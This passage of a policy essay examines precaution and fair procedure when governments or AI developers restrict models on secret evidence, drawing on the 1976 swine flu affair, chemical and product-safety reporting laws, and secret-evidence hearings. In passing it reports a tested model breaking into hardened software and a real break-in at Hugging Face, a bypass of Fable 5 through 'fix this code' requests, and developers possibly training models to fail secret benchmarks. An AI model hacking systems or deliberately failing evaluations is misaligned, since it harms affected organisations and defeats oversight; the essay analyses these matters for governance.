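David Sencer, the CDC's director, recommended buying enough vaccine for the whole population, for about $135 million. The flu pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. Under the earlier formula, p > C/H, the programme was worth its price if the chance of a similar epidemic was above 135/3,900, or about 3.5%. On money alone, Sencer had a good case even if he greatly overestimated that chance. But the formula assumes that protection works perfectly, and the $135 million did not include any harm from the vaccine.

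One committee member suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. By some accounts, Sencer and a few others dismissed this idea during a break because they thought distributing the vaccine would take too long. They had some evidence for that, since in 1957 people had received only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed the idea.

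President Gerald Ford approved mass vaccination, and about 40 million people had the injection, but the epidemic never came. The government suspended the programme in December after reports that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and sometimes death.

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg reviewed the affair for the US health department in 1978. They thought experts had been overconfident in theories based on meagre evidence, and officials had decided more than they needed to in March, when they could have ordered the vaccine and left the decision to inject it until later. The government also failed to plan for reconsidering the programme if no more cases appeared.

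A developer that builds safeguards while it tests a model, as in the earlier worked example, also separates preparation from use. But the developer would have more trouble knowing when to stand down. Doctors and laboratories were looking for swine flu in 1976, so each month without a case was real evidence against an epidemic. A month without a known AI-assisted attack is weaker evidence, because attackers try to avoid notice.

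### Duties to report a suspected danger

Unlike the CDC, which had no reason to hide a case of flu, a manufacturer may have good reason to hide a fault in its product. Bommasani and colleagues describe how long such concealment can last without a duty to disclose. The first warning US regulators required on cigarette packs, in 1966, was a single line. Much of what the tobacco companies knew emerged only through lawsuits. In 1998 the companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200–240 billion over the next 25 years.

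Two US laws require companies to report some dangers much earlier. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers chemicals. The Consumer Product Safety Commission enforces Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, which covers household goods such as toys and appliances. Neither law covers tobacco, but both require a company to report once it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that there is a danger.

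| | Chemicals: section 8(e) | Consumer products: section 15(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Companies that make, import, process or distribute the chemical | Makers, importers, distributors and retailers |
| What the information must reasonably support | That the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment | That the product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or breaks a safety rule |
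| Deadline | "Immediately", which the EPA generally treats as within 30 days, or 24 hours for emergency contamination | "Immediately", which the commission treats as within 24 hours, after up to ten working days to investigate if the company is unsure |
| Civil penalty in the statute, before inflation | Up to $37,500 per violation per day | For knowing violations, up to $100,000 each and $15 million for a related series |
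| Possible prison term | Up to one year for a knowing or wilful violation | Up to five years for a knowing and wilful violation |

Companies therefore have to report before they have proof. The commission's rules let a company deny in the same report that its product is defective, so it can report a suspected defect without admitting fault.

Under the AI laws in California and New York, a developer's deadline runs from when it learns of an incident, usually after somebody has been harmed. The older chemical and consumer product laws require a report when a company learns of a danger, even if it has not yet harmed anyone. Under the chemical wording, OpenAI might not have had to report its 7 August finding about Astra, because a test that can't rule out a danger does not necessarily support the conclusion that the danger exists. By 1 September, after experts had watched the model break into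 hardened software, the company would have had little excuse for not reporting. The consumer wording requires less evidence because it covers a defect that "could" create a hazard. But hacking skill is not a defect in a model that is working as designed. It is more like a chemical's toxicity, so an AI law might need to combine the chemical act's broader scope with the consumer act's lower standard of evidence.

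Such a law would be harder to apply to AI. Toxicologists have standard animal tests and broadly agree that cancer and birth defects are serious, so two companies with the same rat study should usually reach similar conclusions about reporting it. Two AI developers with the same strange transcript might disagree about whether to report it, and if the law were vague about what companies must report, one could send everything and another nothing.

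Thirty days is also a long time for a model that changes every week. A limit of ten working days for investigation, followed by a report within 24 hours, would suit AI better. Even that might have been too slow for the alert at OpenAI on 27 June, because the ten working days would have ended around when Hugging Face announced the break-in. But the limit would have required somebody to investigate the alert properly instead of letting the test continue.

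### How often are early warnings false?

A duty to report suspicions will produce some false alarms, and critics of precaution expect many. Hansen and Tickner tried to check this in a study for the European Environment Agency by collecting 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that a government overreacted to a health or environmental risk. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the suspected risk was not real.

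Only four cases passed: the swine flu programme, a 1977 US decision to require warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, US regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

The researchers found that the danger was real in about a third of the 88 cases, including acid rain, which had damaged some sensitive forests. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled. The rest included alarms that led to no regulation and cases in which removing one danger would have created another. For example, nitrites in cured meat can form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism. In 1978, US regulators required bacon makers to use less nitrite and add a compound that blocks the harmful reaction, rather than banning nitrites. This and wider changes by the food industry helped cut the nitrite left in cured meat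 by about four-fifths over 20 years.

The evidence does not support a claim as broad as Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that "fear of false positives is misplaced". An earlier paper on the same research, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, likewise concluded that such fears are not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle.

Finding four false alarms among 88 cases doesn't show how often precautions prove unnecessary, because the researchers started from complaints about overreaction, mostly in a few critical books, rather than from a full list of precautions. They also didn't count any unsettled case as a false alarm, although some may yet prove to be one. Counting only the four false alarms and the roughly 30 real dangers, about one in eight was false. That is much higher than four in 88, but it isn't a reliable general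 rate either, because critics chose the cases.

The Scientific Alliance, a group that opposes much precautionary regulation, made some of these criticisms in an article published by Cambridge Network. It called the confidence threshold subjective and objected to the requirement for government action. It was less fair in saying that the researchers had left the scare over the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine as an open question. In their main discussion of the scare, the researchers report that large studies found no link with autism, and they exclude the case because no government restricted the vaccine.

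That exclusion still leaves out real harm. Vaccination rates fell in the United Kingdom because parents were frightened, even though officials kept recommending the vaccine. The definition also excludes excessive responses to real dangers. Hansen and Tickner would not count a case as a false alarm if a government spent billions to remove a tiny but real risk.

By Hansen and Tickner's definition, most of the AI precautions of 2025 and 2026 could never count as false alarms, because companies took them voluntarily. According to OpenAI's own later tests, its August warning about Astra proved right within 25 days. Anthropic's extra protections for Claude Opus 4 would belong with the unsettled cases. The order against Fable 5 was a government action, but the public evidence about it is too incomplete for "high confidence" either way, so Hansen and Tickner would probably classify it as "the jury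 is still out".

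## What would make action on unseen evidence fair?

When a precaution rests on unpublished evidence, the people it harms can't show that it was a false alarm. Legion LegalTech lost access to Fable 5 because of a report it had never seen. Likewise, if a developer decides that a worrying test result is no reason to delay a model, the people the model might harm can't examine that decision. Hugging Face had no say in how closely OpenAI watched the test that ended in a break-in.

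### Error, favouritism and self-interest

When evidence is secret, its mistakes can go unnoticed. Commerce officials seem to have overestimated how much Amazon's bypass added to what other public models could already do. METR found that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer behind its report on Opus 4.6, a mistake that readers of the report could not have caught.

Secrecy can also hide favouritism, even when the finding is correct. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, early access to a model before an election. A company could favour its investors in the same way. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, was among the first partners to receive Mythos Preview. There were good security reasons for that,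 but outsiders have to trust that there were no other reasons.

People can use a safety claim for their own ends. A company about to sell shares may play down a bad result, and an official may use a safety claim to punish a critic. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and presented this as a security judgement. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon found "unlawful retaliation" and no meaningful threat to national security.

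No single safeguard deals with all of these problems. An independent test could catch a mistake, but officials could still give their friends a model they had correctly judged dangerous. Public criteria for choosing partners would make that harder but would not correct a bad test.

### What each safeguard would require

Before any case arises, a government needs a law that covers what it wants to do. For AI, the law should say whether it applies to hosted models, published weights or both. Commerce's order was open to challenge because using a hosted model may not count as an export, and other existing powers may not fit any better. According to the Harvard Law Review, the Treasury's sanctions powers are an even weaker legal basis, partly because Congress has barred their use against "informational materials". A company doesn't need a statute to restrict its own product, but it can limit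 its discretion by publishing its policy in advance, as OpenAI did when it defined "Critical".

The law or policy should also state how strong the evidence must be and what it must show. One possible standard is reasonable grounds to believe that a model gives attackers a serious ability they can't get from other available models. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that officials can publish a standard without revealing their tests. For decades, export-control rules stated the encryption key lengths at which a product became controlled, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. No single number describes an AI model's abilities as neatly as key length describes encryption, and De Mooy accepts that the usual substitute, computing power used in training, is only a rough screen.

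When officials act, they should give the developer written reasons and a chance to reply. Sharing the details with the developer is usually safe because it already has the model, and it has to understand a flaw to fix it. Customers need to know only what kind of danger officials suspect, what officials have restricted and when the restriction will end. The reply need not take long, since Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with other models by the evening of the order.

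Someone with no stake in the answer should then repeat the test and also run it on rival models. CAISI is the obvious candidate in the United States, but its independence is in doubt. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, which it calls CAISSI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If the White House both supervises the testers and wants a model restricted, the testers' agreement is weaker evidence. Developers shouldn't choose the reviewer either, for the reasons METR's experience suggests.

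If the danger is real, officials should use the narrowest measure that works. With a hosted model, they could ask the developer to block one type of request, or to limit the riskiest abilities to verified users, before they demand a full withdrawal. Every restriction should lapse on a fixed date unless officials justify renewing it. De Mooy wants models to go ahead by default when the time for review runs out. That would stop officials from blocking a model indefinitely by doing nothing, but it would reward a developer that withheld information until the deadline. The review period should therefore start only when the reviewers have the information they need.

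An appeal should go to someone who did not make the decision, can see all the evidence and can lift the restriction. Courts can sometimes do this quickly. One temporarily blocked the government's ban on Anthropic's products more than two months before the August ruling that FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) describes. Once a fix is in place, the decision-maker should publish the evidence, apart from any details that are still dangerous. Publication comes too late to help the people affected, but officials and executives have more reason to be careful if they know outsiders will eventually read the evidence.

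### Answering evidence that a party cannot fully see

Sometimes a government has a good reason to keep evidence even from the developer, for example because it came from a spy. Courts have faced this problem in terrorism and deportation cases. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in Chahal v United Kingdom that Britain's way of reviewing deportations based on secret evidence was inadequate. Parliament responded the next year by introducing special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue on behalf of the person it concerns. An advocate can talk freely with that person before reading the secret file, but afterwards generally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with them. The advocate can still press for more disclosure and challenge the evidence in a closed hearing.

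In A and Others v United Kingdom (2009), the European court later required the government to tell a suspect directly enough about the allegations for him to give the advocate useful instructions. Lawyers often call this minimum the gist. An allegation that a man had met named suspects at a particular place on a particular date was specific enough, since he could show that he had been elsewhere. Two other men knew only that the government accused them of raising money for terrorists. The government kept secret the evidence linking the money to terrorism, so they had no real chance to answer.

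An American appeals court applied a similar idea to a company in Ralls v CFIUS (2014). The president had ordered a Chinese-owned firm to give up wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that the firm should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, though not the classified evidence.

For Fable 5, a useful gist would have been that the model finds flaws in code when a user asks it to "fix this code". That sentence would have been enough for Anthropic to run the same test on other models. Telling Anthropic only that someone had found a serious jailbreak would have been as unhelpful as the bare accusation of fundraising.

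Special advocates are among the strongest critics of this system. In 2011 most of them told the British government that closed hearings were inherently unfair. An advocate who can't ask the accused about a secret allegation may miss an innocent explanation that only the accused knows. They also complained that they had no practical way to call their own expert witnesses. That would be a serious weakness in an AI case. The advocate would need the help of a security-cleared engineer, because a lawyer working alone might not think to ask whether a cheaper model could do the same thing. Governments may also come to rely on secret hearings. In 2013 Parliament extended them to ordinary civil cases that involve national security.

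### The unpublished US framework

Outsiders can't tell whether the US framework for reviewing models has most of these safeguards. The order of 2 June made the hacking benchmark and the threshold for review secret, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order did not classify the framework itself. Officials showed the finished document to a group of companies in August but declined to publish it.

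The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the government's AI evaluation framework on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Two weeks later the government had handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) said in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then reached an agreement, but the government still refused to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

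That refusal came on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials withheld every page of 30 records. One was the seven-page framework itself. Another was a draft of the executive order, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 were messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access.

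| Safeguard | What the public knows about the framework |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Officials withheld the record that they say covers it |
| Evidence standard | The threshold is secret |
| Notice and reasons | Officials may share the threshold with developers "as appropriate" |
| Independent review | Several agencies take part, but no outside reviewer is known |
| Chance to reply | Nothing |
| Narrowest measure | Nothing |
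| Expiry | The government gets up to 30 days before partners do, with no known limit on the partners-only stage |
| Appeal | Nothing |
| Later publication | The White House plans none |

The framework may contain some of the missing safeguards, but a developer can't rely on a right it hasn't read about. Even the companies' own staff may not know what is in the framework. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* pointed out that most of them have no security clearance.

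Objections have come from both left and right. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, said in June that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to release a model. Officials had not finished the framework then, but finishing it may not have helped much. People briefed on it told Axios that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", the terms that decide which models it covers (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute had the same worry about the order, though he called it "a step in the right direction" (PBS News, *Trump signs executive order*).

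In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center, a liberal law institute, asked who has the final say if the 30 days run out and officials still disagree with the developer. Formally, the developer can release the model, but few would dare to after what happened to Anthropic. The Brennan Center also warned that developers and other well-connected people could take their case directly to President Trump. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October 2026 article for Lawfare, Conner added that outsiders don't know whether the framework lets companies share models with foreign governments.

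More than two dozen groups, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, signed a letter organised partly by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They accepted that some passages might have to stay secret. But they objected that the government was hiding the basic rules, and that sharing them only with the largest companies would put smaller ones at a disadvantage.

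No public evidence shows that officials have chosen partners for political reasons. They say the names come from customer lists that developers submitted, which would be an innocent explanation. But in that case, organisations without an existing tie to a large developer probably have little chance of early access. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with access and found no published criteria for joining them.

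The government defends its approach partly on security grounds. In its letter, it said that releasing the information could cause "grave damage to national security", and also cited commercial confidentiality and legal privilege. The White House has emphasised that the process is voluntary and does not cover all new models, because broader oversight would chill free speech and innovation. An informal process is also quick. Officials finished this one in two months, whereas a statute might have taken years.

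These reasons justify some of the secrecy. If developers knew the benchmark questions, they could train a model to fail them, and spies could use a list of partners to work out where to look for an unreleased model. It is much harder to believe that nothing in the seven pages of procedure could be released, since the executive order had already outlined them publicly. The government can tell the public which law it is using without releasing its lawyers' private advice. A columnist at Semafor suggested that officials aren't hiding much because the methods for judging these models are still so new. If so, publication would do little harm, and outsiders might help improve the methods.

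### Proposals for a statutory power

Most of these critics accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress even allows that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It cites two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts.

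A broader alternative is approval regulation, under which a developer must show that a model is safe before training or releasing it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compare this with the way US agencies license aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. Congress could start from the order's benchmark. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that this benchmark could support a mandatory system later.

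Some proposals are less binding than they sound. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a plan for compulsory testing by CAISI before release. Under the plan, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the tests ran late. Whether a model was fully tested before release would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. Capacity is a problem elsewhere in the government too. The Brennan Center reported that the main federal cybersecurity agency, which helps to design the secret tests, had lost a third of its staff.

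Any such law would face legal obstacles. Mark and Scher think the agencies need new authority from Congress, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorize decisions of major economic or political importance. They also warn that detailed regulations could take too long to write for a technology that changes this fast.

Free speech is another difficulty, since American courts are suspicious of any rule that requires official permission to publish. Mark and Scher believe that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the status of weights unclear but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system even so. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) sees only a narrow path left for federal regulation of models with published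 weights.

The safeguards that courts usually demand are close to those of fair procedure. In Freedman v Maryland (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court said a censor could hold back a film only briefly and must then promptly go to court and prove its case. A law that met those conditions for AI models would be fairer and more likely to survive a legal challenge.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, prefers voluntary testing because it expects future administrations to turn any official choke point into "a tool of political power". The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this a serious worry. But the United States already has an informal choke point, and an administration can abuse that more easily than a formal power subject to a deadline and review by a judge.

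### A short hold, then a full review

Officials can act fairly even when they can't wait for a hearing, such as when a model is helping someone attack hospitals. The law has long allowed them to act first and justify themselves afterwards. In North American Cold Storage v Chicago (1908), the Supreme Court let city officials seize food they considered rotten without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue later. American judges can also issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days.

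Congress could apply the same idea to AI models. The time limits here are only illustrative:

1. A named official orders a hold of up to 72 hours, on reasonable grounds to believe that a model could soon enable serious harm. The developer gets the finding in writing. The public learns that the hold exists and when it ends.
2. During those 72 hours, independent testers repeat the finding on the model and its rivals. The developer replies and can propose a milder fix.
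3. To extend the hold, the official must show stronger evidence to a judge, who can allow up to 14 more days. If the developer can't see part of the evidence, a special advocate and a technical expert challenge it.
4. The restriction then lapses unless the official wins a full hearing, where affected customers can also give evidence.
5. Within 90 days of the end of the hold, the official publishes the reasons and as much of the evidence as is safe.

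Under this timetable, a hold on Fable 5 that began when Lutnick's letter arrived would have expired on Monday 15 June. Testers could have spent the weekend trying Amazon's requests on other models. On the public evidence, a judge would probably have refused an extension, unless the warnings from the other companies were more serious than anyone has shown. Officials would also have needed a separate reason to restrict Mythos 5.

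A short hold does less harm than a long one, but it also prevents less. Using the figures from the earlier worked example, a three-day hold would do about 0.43 units of harm. If it prevented a tenth of the 30 units of harm from a dangerous release, it would be worthwhile when the chance of danger was above about 14%. If attackers were already using the flaw, more of the harm would fall within the three days, so weaker evidence would be enough to justify the hold. The hold is also worth more if testers use the time well.

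Officials could still misuse the power. They might order one hold after another, so the law should forbid a second hold based on the same evidence. They might also time a hold to spoil a company's launch, and even a three-day delay could do lasting damage. The promise of later publication would discourage this but not prevent it.

Developers could adopt most of this timetable for their own decisions without waiting for Congress. A company that paused a model could announce when the pause would end, let an outside reviewer repeat the test, and later publish what it had found. None of this would work once a model's weights had been published. Officials would have to order that hold before release, when far fewer people outside the company would know there was anything to review.
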